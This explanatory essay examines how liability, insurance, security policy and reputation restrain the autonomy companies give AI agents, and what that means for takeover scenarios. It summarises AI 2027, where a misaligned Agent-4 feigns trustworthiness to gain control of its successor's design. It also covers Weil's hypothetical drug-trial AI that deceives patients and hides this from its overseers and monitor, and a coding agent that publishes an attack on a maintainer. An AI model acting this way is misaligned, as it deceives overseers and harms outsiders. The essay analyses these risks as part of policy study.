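# Legal, insurance and reputational restraints on the autonomy companies give AI agents

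## What permissions an AI agent gets, and why takeover scenarios depend on them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps as well as write text. It might read a company's files, run a program, send an email or place an order. The company that runs the agent decides which of these actions it may take without a person's approval. The law on who pays for damage, the company's own security rules, the terms of its insurance and the prospect of a bad news story all influence that decision. Managers care about these pressures for business reasons. People who work on AI safety also care about them because many AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, begin with a company that gives its agents a great deal of freedom. If commercial caution stops companies from doing that, those scenarios become less likely.

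### What a permission consists of

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents by their tools in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), because you can tell from the tools most of what an agent can do in the world. A permission is something an agent is both technically able and allowed to do with its tools. Telling an agent to leave the customer database alone is weak protection if it has the password.

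*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the permissions OpenAI sets when its staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex can write only inside certain folders. It can reach approved internet addresses, is blocked from others (such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text), and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its credentials (the logins and keys that open other systems) are kept in the computer's secure store and work only with OpenAI's company account. Codex can run harmless commands freely but must stop for review before running dangerous ones. Administrators set the most important limits, which staff cannot override. Logs record requests, approvals, results and blocked connections, so that the security team can later work out why the agent did something odd.

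The list also includes the agent's spending limit, which works like the limit on a company card, and whether its actions can be undone. For example, a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer.

Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose scoring the software that runs an agent on two attributes, impact and oversight. Credentials, write access, money and internet access determine how much impact an agent can have, while approvals and logs determine how closely people oversee it. A company can limit an agent's impact or increase oversight, but it takes on a different kind of risk if it loosens both controls at once.

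### One mistake at three settings

Coding agents are the natural example because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

A hypothetical firm of sixty people sells appointment-booking software to 400 dental clinics. Its production system is the live software and data that the clinics depend on, not a test copy. A manager asks the firm's AI agent to delete patient accounts that nobody has used for ten years. The agent gets the date wrong and writes a command that deletes every account without a visit in the past month.

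At the first setting, the agent only suggests changes. A programmer reads the command and decides whether to run it. If she notices the date, the mistake takes a few minutes to fix. If she misses it, she deletes the accounts herself, and people will treat it as her error.

At the second setting, the agent does the work but stops at an approval step, where a person must agree before the action goes ahead. This protection depends on the programmer's attention, and she may have already approved forty requests in the past few hours. If she carelessly approves a harmful action on a test copy, she has to spend an afternoon restoring data. The same mistake on the production system does as much damage as if there were no approval step, though such damage should happen less often than it would without one.

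At the third setting, the agent holds the production password and acts alone. It deletes the accounts at four in the afternoon, and receptionists find their patients missing from the system. The firm restores last night's backup, which wipes out every booking made that day. The overtime and refunds are a first-party loss, meaning damage an agent does to the company that runs it. The clinics' lost income and the patients' missed treatment are third-party harm, meaning damage to anyone outside that company. If the agent's credentials also reach the backups, it could delete those too, and the firm may not survive. Something similar happened in July 2025, when an agent on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a user's production database.

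The choice between the second and third settings depends on these costs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the programmer must approve every action that could touch live data. Each approval takes $1.80 of her time, she catches nine bad actions in ten, and each bad action that gets through costs the firm $200,000. Approval then saves an average of $180,000 for every bad action the agent attempts, so it breaks even when one action in 100,000 is bad. The firm should drop the approval step only if the agent's rate of bad actions is lower than that. If the clinics sue and the insurer refuses to pay, raising the loss to $2 million, the break-even rate falls to one in a million.

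A restraint is an extra expected cost, whether legal, insurance-related, security-related or reputational, that leads a company to give an agent fewer permissions. Under a restraint, an agent must be more reliable before the company will let it work unsupervised, but agents may still become that reliable.

Real products have settings close to these three. OpenAI's Codex has a read-only mode, a mode for editing files and running routine commands inside one workspace, and a "danger-full-access" mode that removes the limits on file and network access. The middle mode has no network access unless the user turns it on. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an action in a connected app always needs approval if the tool's label marks it as destructive.

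Developers have added a setting between the second and the third, in which an AI model approves actions. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's current documentation makes "auto mode" the default for interactive sessions, and in this mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By default, that model blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the granting of access rights, though a user can lift some blocks by naming the exact action. The default setting has therefore moved some way towards autonomy, but the actions most likely to ruin the dental firm are still blocked by default.

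One exception is that organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode. Legal duty seems to be the reason for this more cautious default, but the restraint is mild because those organisations can still switch auto mode on.

### What *AI 2027* takes for granted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast told as the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI developer. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their expected dates later, but the argument about permissions doesn't depend on the year.

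In the story, the agents that the public buys in 2025 check in with their users, for example to confirm a purchase. The company OpenBrain uses its best models for AI research and keeps the strongest ones in-house. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. By June it runs 250,000, which "autonomously write, test, and push code" (pushing code means sending it to the shared codebase). A quarter of the company's computing power goes to experiments. Human researchers give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up. People can read only a small fraction of what the agents produce, so weaker AI models check the rest.

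In September OpenBrain switches to Agent-4, running 300,000 copies that think at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. Its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended, and Agent-3, its supervisor, is much less capable. This corresponds to the third setting in the dental firm example, with an AI reviewer in place of the programmer and OpenBrain's own code and models in place of the patient accounts.

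Permissions are central because Agent-4 can rely on them and doesn't try to break out. As long as it looks trustworthy, OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, which Agent-4 plans to build to serve its own goals. If a person had to approve every code change, this route would mostly close, because a day of Agent-3's work takes humans several days to check, and the agents would spend nearly all their time waiting.

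Takeover in the scenario depends mainly on authority that OpenBrain grants its agents. But narrow permissions alone wouldn't make the company safe. Its safety team finds as early as January that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers and copy itself there, and an agent that can do this could take access that nobody gave it.

### Would companies really delegate this much?

Companies don't usually give broad permissions to systems that fail unpredictably, which is a good argument for sceptics of takeover scenarios. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right still makes a mistake about once every thousand actions. The mistakes that matter are the rare, expensive ones, and months without one are weak evidence that none will happen. A customer harmed by such a mistake cannot sue the agent, so she sues the company that ran it, and the company's insurer may refuse the claim. Newspapers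 report the story, and other companies tighten their own rules after reading it. Even a finance director who has never heard of AI takeover has these reasons to limit an agent's permissions. AI developers also have investors, insurers and large customers, so they should have the same fears and delegate slowly.

The AI 2027 team accepts much of this for ordinary business. It wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with its best-known critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies. The article forecasts that, short of strong general AI, rare errors will keep AI systems unsuitable for settings that demand high reliability through at least 2029.

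The two sides disagree about AI research. In the same Asterisk article, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AIs automate that research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's longer response to the critics, predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which present limits on what AI can do would no longer matter. This prediction is about capability, so someone who says that companies will be too frightened to delegate can accept all of it.

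The better reply is that a developer has more reason than the dental firm to drop the approval step for its own research. This research is internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the company that developed it. A bad action there usually spoils an experiment and wastes some computing time, so the loss is far smaller than at the dental firm's clinics. The approval step also costs much more than the dental firm's $1.80, because it holds up research that the company believes will put it ahead of its rivals.

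Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI does more of the research, and competition to make developers automate "as rapidly as they can", even if they dislike the consequences. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* is named on the report. The participants also disagreed about how far automation will go. Some thought it would stall on tasks that AI cannot do, in which case people would stay involved because the work needs them, whatever permissions the agents have.

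One weakness of the reply is that research agents work close to a developer's most valuable property, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so a mistake can be ruinous even when no customer is involved. OpenAI's limits on Codex also apply to its own employees, which is some evidence that security concerns lead developers to restrict the agents they use internally. But the same setup includes a second AI that can approve low-risk requests, and even high-risk ones when the user has given enough authority, which resembles a much milder form of what OpenBrain does.

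Nobody can sue while a company's agents stay inside its own systems, but agents with an internet connection can harm outsiders, who can then go to court. Agents may get such a connection during training. Much of a modern model's training consists of reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and earns a reward for success. One such task in *AI 2027* gives a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips and an internet connection.

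Bad publicity comes late in the scenario, in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo on Agent-4's misalignment. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the leading Chinese developer is just two months behind, and OpenBrain's chief executive proposes adding safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The scenario then has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on, so the outcome depends, in effect, on how much bad publicity can restrain a developer with a close rival.

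### Four restraints, two settings

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Security policy is a company's rules for access to its own systems. Insurance restrains companies through what insurers refuse to cover and what they require before covering anything. Reputation here means the customers, investors and political goodwill that a company loses after a public failure. These restraints have different effects in the two settings.

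| Restraint | A business using agents | A developer's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Customers and other outsiders can sue | Outsiders can sue only if the harm reaches them |
| Security policy | Limits protect live systems and customer data | Limits protect model weights and code, but slow research |
| Insurance | An insurer can exclude AI losses or demand controls | A spoiled experiment is unlikely to lead to a claim |
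| Reputation | Customers see the failure and may leave | The public may learn of a failure only from a disclosure or a leak |

Unlike the other restraints, security policy can work when nobody outside the company knows that anything happened. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows whom to blame, an insurer needs a claim or an application form, and a scandal needs an audience. Security policy is therefore probably the main restraint inside a developer, but it is also the one that management can relax on its own. Promises to outsiders may not cover internal use at all. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counted only external release as deployment, so the institute learned nothing.

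Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would matter even if it had no effect on AI laboratories. Toner and colleagues describe a possible lag between automated research inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere, which could occur if AI systems need new data and trial and error in each field. Cautious customers could lengthen that lag and give governments more time to respond.

### What each kind of evidence can show

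Economic theory can show when a company that pays for harm should hold back, but it cannot measure how much any particular company expects to pay. Statutes and court rulings determine who pays, but don't show whether the people who set permissions know about them. Insurance contracts list what insurers exclude and which controls they require, though a company can sign one and change very little. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of a company cutting an agent's permissions after damage, but they cover only damage that became public, and often rely on the company's own account. Surveys record what managers believe they allow, which may differ from what their programmers switch on. Usage data avoids that problem, but Anthropic can analyse only the traffic of its own models, relies on Claude to classify it, and cannot see a human check that happens later in a customer's system. Such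 data can show that people keep an approval step, but not whether they fear a lawsuit or have never changed the default. For research inside the developers, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to disclose, which Toner and colleagues describe as patchy and voluntary. For example, a developer can publish careful rules for the coding agents on its employees' laptops and nothing about the agents in its training runs.

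## Theory: when liability should make a company hold back

The dental firm's break-even calculation is one case of a more general rule. On purely financial grounds, a company should remove an approval step if

B > p × (O + sH + R)

B is what the company gains by letting the agent act alone, for example in saved staff time, and p is the probability that removing the step leads to a serious accident a person would have stopped. O is the company's own loss in that accident, H is the harm to outsiders, and s is the share of H that the law makes the company pay. R is the reputational loss. All of these cover the same period, say a year.

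Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a similar rule, under which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They also suggest that many firms still ask a person to sign off because the companies that sell agents often disclaim responsibility for the damage from mistakes, and the firms that use them want somebody to be accountable.

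### The rule with invented figures

Every figure in this table is invented.

| | Ordinary firm | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from removing the approval step (B) | $2 million | $500 million |
| Probability of a serious accident (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Own loss (O) | $5 million | $100 million |
| Third-party harm the company must pay (sH) | half of $40 million | half of $200 million |
| Reputational loss (R) | $80 million | $1 billion |
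| Expected cost | $2.1 million | $60 million |
| Decision | keeps the step | removes it |

The developer's agent is more likely to cause an accident than the ordinary firm's, and each type of cost from an accident is higher for the developer. The developer's expected cost is about 29 times the ordinary firm's, but its gain is 250 times as large, so it still delegates.

The ordinary firm is close to break-even, so liability determines its choice. Without the $20 million legal bill, its expected cost would fall to $1.7 million and it would remove the step. The developer is so far from break-even that it would remove the step even if the law made it pay for all $200 million of the harm, because its expected cost would rise only to $65 million. The legal bill would have to reach about $8.9 billion before the developer would keep the step.

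Damage to reputation is the largest loss in both columns. Some of this is not a loss to society, because a customer who leaves one company usually buys from another. The ordinary firm may therefore be more careful than the damage justifies, since it would gain $2 million and the expected damage to itself and outsiders together is $0.9 million.

No real firm knows p this precisely. A company with five times the ordinary firm's risk would still have about a one-in-three chance of going ten years without an accident.

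### What counts as carelessness

The share s depends first on whether the company did anything wrong. Under negligence, the usual rule in American accident law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose in New York Harbor with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

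In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the injury L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B < PL. Hand accepted that the attendant could sometimes leave the barge, but held that someone should have been aboard during working hours in such a crowded harbor. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the barge's sinking.

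The burden of keeping an approval step equals the gain from dropping it, so B means the same thing in Hand's formula and in the decision rule. For the ordinary firm, PL is 2% of $40 million, or $0.8 million, and B is $2 million. Because B is larger, a court that applied the formula correctly would not find the firm negligent for dropping the step. The $20 million legal bill must then have another source, such as a promise in a customer contract, a rule that makes the firm pay even when it was careful, or an even chance that the court misapplies the formula.

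The answer changes for a narrower precaution. Suppose the firm could require approval only for deletions of live data, which would cost $50,000 a year and prevent half the accidents. This would save outsiders $400,000 a year on average, so leaving it out would be negligent.

Courts tend to look for particular precautions of this kind. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, if a firm's agent wiped a customer's records, a court would probably ask about backups and passwords. It would be much less likely to ask whether the firm should have used an agent at all. Negligence law therefore gives a firm good reason to put safeguards on its agents' most dangerous actions, but little reason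 to use fewer agents.

Selective checks also look cheap in the one test available here. Xu and colleagues applied them to 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, the researchers calculated the dollar losses using their own rules because there is no history of settled claims for agents yet. Their risk score is also a weak predictor. Given a dangerous run and a safe one, it rates the dangerous one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

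Even when somebody was clearly at fault, several parties may share liability. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. The man had authorized the outreach but not the payment, and the agent's developer could hardly have predicted that deal. One answer is that developers can foresee this general kind of error, even if they can't foresee each one. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the fault. California has at least barred companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence.

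In the invented example, the ordinary firm keeps its approval step if it expects to pay for more than 37.5% of the harm to outsiders. A firm that doesn't know whether its share will be 20% or 80% can't use this rule to decide, and its lawyers will probably tell it to keep the step.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, which limits how much liability can deter it, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

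In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the company must pay for every accident it causes but its assets y are smaller than L, it can pay at most y. If it also cares only about its average outcome, it will minimize x + p(x)y instead. Extra care then reduces its expected payments by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the company takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

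The harms that worry people are larger than even a large AI company could pay for. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion whose agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $100 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The company would therefore remove an approval step to gain $300 million, even if that step prevented the whole risk.

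The legal rule also affects whether this company takes a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $80 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, the precaution saves the company only $50 million, so it declines. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if courts accept the precaution as reasonable care. The precaution then saves $100 million, so the company takes it. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, which reworks his model, finds the reverse when care costs money and not just effort, so the ranking is not a safe basis for policy.

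Neither rule helps if the harm is a successful AI takeover, because there would be no working court and perhaps nobody to sue. Liability can influence the company only beforehand, through smaller accidents or conditions imposed before the agent runs.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which American law already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. When a small accident shows that a company had been running the risk of an uninsurable one, he would add punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation.

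In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a drug trial. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and the weaker AI that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the court awards each of the hundred patients $20 million in punitive damages.

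Existing law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, which here is 200 times. Weil accepts that legislation is more likely than a court ruling to allow such awards. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. By his account, they would use accident law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that accident law develops too slowly and that some developers will misjudge their own risk and carry on regardless.

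The 0.2% estimate is harder to defend than the legal theory. The company would owe $200 million if the jury picked 0.02% and $20 billion if it picked 2%. Weil replies that every policy against catastrophic risk needs some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't give a company a number it can plan around.

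The proposal also needs many near misses for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a company and its insurers could pay, but only ten times larger with ten. Ten would be just enough for the trillion-dollar company above, but each near miss would have to cost it everything it owns.

A company could also respond by preventing embarrassing small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his article. He would tie the damages to how much preventing the small accident also reduces the large risk. That seems right in principle, though the jury would have to estimate that reduction as well.

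As Weil himself notes, his proposal is poorly suited to takeover scenarios because a capable system with hidden goals would try to avoid small accidents. A company with an agent like Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would see no near misses, so it would not expect punitive damages.

As a backup, Weil would require developers to carry insurance that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that they have to convince an insurer before they can proceed. This is the part of his plan most relevant to internal research, because the requirement could apply to training as well as release, and an insurer can refuse cover before anyone is hurt, whereas punitive damages need an injured person to sue. However, insurers can only charge for losses that somebody has to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance without liability is unlikely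 to make companies bear the cost of their risks.

Companies won't buy enough liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses he could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Making insurance compulsory fixes that, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it can lead customers to take less care if insurers can't observe their behavior. An insurer can easily check that a company requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but it would struggle to find out whether that person reads what she approves.

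### Do markets keep people in control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI largely out of self-interest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, which will deter companies from handing over whole tasks despite the temptation. A system will have to perform well on less important decisions before anyone gives it important ones, and a system that breaks rules to reach its goal will fail at that earlier stage.

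They also argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are expensive. They had earlier collected about 50 examples of software being used to predict people's behaviour or outcomes and make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car can't safely crash thousands of times to learn.

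Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. They think a company that required this would either end up with reviewers who approve everything without checking or lose to a less careful rival. They expect companies to rely instead on monitoring, reversible actions, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that nobody gets more access than a task needs. Anthropic's decision to let a second model review most of Claude Code's actions by default fits this quite well. So companies could drop approval steps without proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, as long as permissions stay narrow.

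Their best commercial evidence also comes from self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is persuasive about cars, but it covers only a handful of companies, in an industry where crashes are visible, everyone knows whose car crashed, and a regulator can take a company's cars off the road.

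The same essay says that on social media it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and that competition seems to have outweighed caution. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar explanation for the earlier races to the bottom on safety in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies could leave other people to bear the losses from accidents. Their optimism about markets therefore holds only where sH and R are large, and they want regulation to cover the other cases.

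In one of their own examples, though, high stakes did not stop hospitals from using a tool that worked badly. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it had learned to look for antibiotics that a doctor had already prescribed for sepsis. The hospitals had trusted a test result, as a company might trust an agent that has behaved well so far.

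### The exception for internal use

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's risk comes from deploying it in the world, and much less from developing it. They expect AI to automate its own development gradually, and they think faster progress in methods would not remove the obstacles to using AI elsewhere. An AI developer that uses agents for its own research is developing and deploying AI at the same time, and it does not face most of the obstacles they describe.

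The developer doesn't need to persuade a cautious customer, explain its unwritten know-how to an outside supplier or wait for a regulator to approve the product. Its staff built the agent and can reorganize their own work around it. The developer can usually rerun a failed experiment the next day, so the agents can learn by trial and error, much as AlphaZero did. Charlotte Stix and her co-authors have raised a similar concern about developers' incentives.

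*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes an exception that supports this objection. They write that slow diffusion protects jobs but not against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. There is no such wait in a developer's research department either, because it has already adopted AI.

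With the invented figures, if the developer's agents can't reach outsiders and the public never hears of an accident, sH and R fall to zero. Only the $100 million of the developer's own losses remains, so the expected cost drops from $60 million to $5 million, against a gain of $500 million. At the same 5% risk, the developer would keep the approval step only if an accident would cost it at least $10 billion.

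Some internal accidents, such as a leak of the model weights or months of training spoiled without anyone noticing, could cost that much. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that unreliable research agents waste expensive computing time, so developers have to test them and widen their permissions gradually. But I see no reason in that reply for a developer to stop widening those permissions once the agents seem reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a powerful enough company might "take down civilization with it" before its carelessness puts it out of business, which is the most extreme case of Shavell's problem.

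### Three predictions

The theory predicts that companies will be most cautious, and become cautious earliest, about permissions that let an agent harm outsiders, such as sending messages, spending money or changing customers' data. An accident with one of these can cause all three losses, while a mistake on a test copy causes only the company's own loss. The prediction is wrong if companies let agents email customers as readily as they let them edit internal drafts. Incidents in which an agent deletes a production database are poor evidence either way, because they hurt both the company and its customers.

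After an accident, a company should usually block the action that caused it and keep using the agent. Suppose the ordinary firm removed its approval step believing p was 1%, then raised its estimate to 3% after an accident. Its expected cost is now $3.15 million, more than its $2 million gain. Restoring approval for everything would give up the whole gain. If blocking deletions of live data costs $100,000 and cuts p to 0.5%, the firm still has a net gain of about $1.4 million. If companies often abandoned agents altogether, or brought back approval for every action, that would be evidence against this prediction.

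Liability should lead AI developers to restrain their research agents mainly where the agents can reach outsiders, for instance through an internet connection or a login to another company's system, and much less in a sealed environment. Limits on internet access alone can't confirm that liability is the reason, because a developer concerned only with protecting its model weights would impose them too. It would be better evidence if a developer tightened its controls after its agents harmed someone outside the company, but not after an equally serious failure that affected only the company itself.

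## Court rulings and statutes: who pays when an agent does harm

No statute sets a figure for s, the share of outsiders' losses that the law makes a company pay. An injured person must show that some company owes her compensation. She can argue this in several ways, and which permissions are risky for a company to give an agent depends on the argument. Courts have decided very few cases about software that acts by itself. Most of the well-known disputes are still at the complaint stage, so their allegations are unproven.

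### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the company could have foreseen. Hand's formula covers only whether the company took reasonable care. Foreseeability may be harder to prove when an agent chose its own steps.

As Yao notes, California's AB 316 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a complete defence. They can still argue that they were careful or that somebody else was at fault.

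An employer usually pays for an employee's careless acts at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It usually doesn't pay when the employee has gone off on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. American law doesn't treat software as an employee, but Yao applies the same distinction to AI agents. If an agent departs from the task its user authorised, Yao would treat this like a frolic and turn to product liability, under which the developer would probably be liable. Courts would read the log of the exchange between user and agent to find where the agent left the task. This is only a proposal, but it gives a company a good reason to keep logs and to give its agents precise instructions.

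In one of Yao's examples, a volunteer who maintains a piece of software reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it fix bugs, reply to people on GitHub and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. These facts come from the maintainer's report, not a court's findings. To win a defamation claim in most American states, he would have to show that the post contained a damaging falsehood and that the operator was at least careless in letting the agent publish it.

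American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A dental clinic that lost a week's bookings would therefore usually have to rely on its contract with the software firm. Negligence claims are a greater risk for a company whose agents can injure people or damage property, for example by rescheduling operations or controlling machinery.

### Statements and contracts made by software

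An agent can also cost a company money through what it tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer. Moffatt had to prove that the airline carelessly gave false information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information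 on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the amount is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many customers. If 10,000 customers relied on that answer and each lost as much as Moffatt, the airline would owe C$6.5 million. The only autonomy a chatbot needs to cause such losses is permission to answer customers without a person checking.

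Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an AI agent can also form a binding contract, even if no person reviewed it. The other side must still show that there was an agreement and that the agent's act counts as the company's own.

The man whose agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship at Davos could have faced a claim of this kind. According to Yao, the organisers threatened to bar him after he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Nobody took the dispute to court. A limit on the agent's payment card wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent promised the money without spending any. A company worried about this should also restrict which agreements its agents can accept.

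An approval step may not protect the person who approves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after the other side questioned whether they existed. A federal judge in New York held the lawyers responsible for the document they had signed and fined them and their firm $5,000.

### Decisions about job applicants

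Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday. He says he received no offers. His complaint alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday wasn't the employer, so it was unclear whether employment discrimination law applied to it. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The applicants must show that the tools put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, which lawyers call disparate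 impact, but they don't need to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

The court later gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Workday could challenge this approval again after both sides exchanged evidence. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the applicants asked to bring a class action that could cover millions of people.

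Workday opposed that request in November. It also asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). The hearing on the class action is due in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and none has awarded damages.

Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and that most customers never used one of the disputed features. It also argues that the applicants haven't shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. That argument gives vendors a reason to leave the final decision to a person at the customer's company. If the applicants win, letting software reject people on its own will be risky for the vendor as well as the employer.

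### Entering other people's systems

Laws against hacking are also a risk for companies whose agents can log in to websites. A company that sues under America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The leading case about an agent concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow this. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of unauthorised conduct in its store since at least November 2024. Labelling the assistant's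 visits would have allowed Amazon to block them, but Perplexity chose not to label them.

Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued, but the appeals court put the order on hold.

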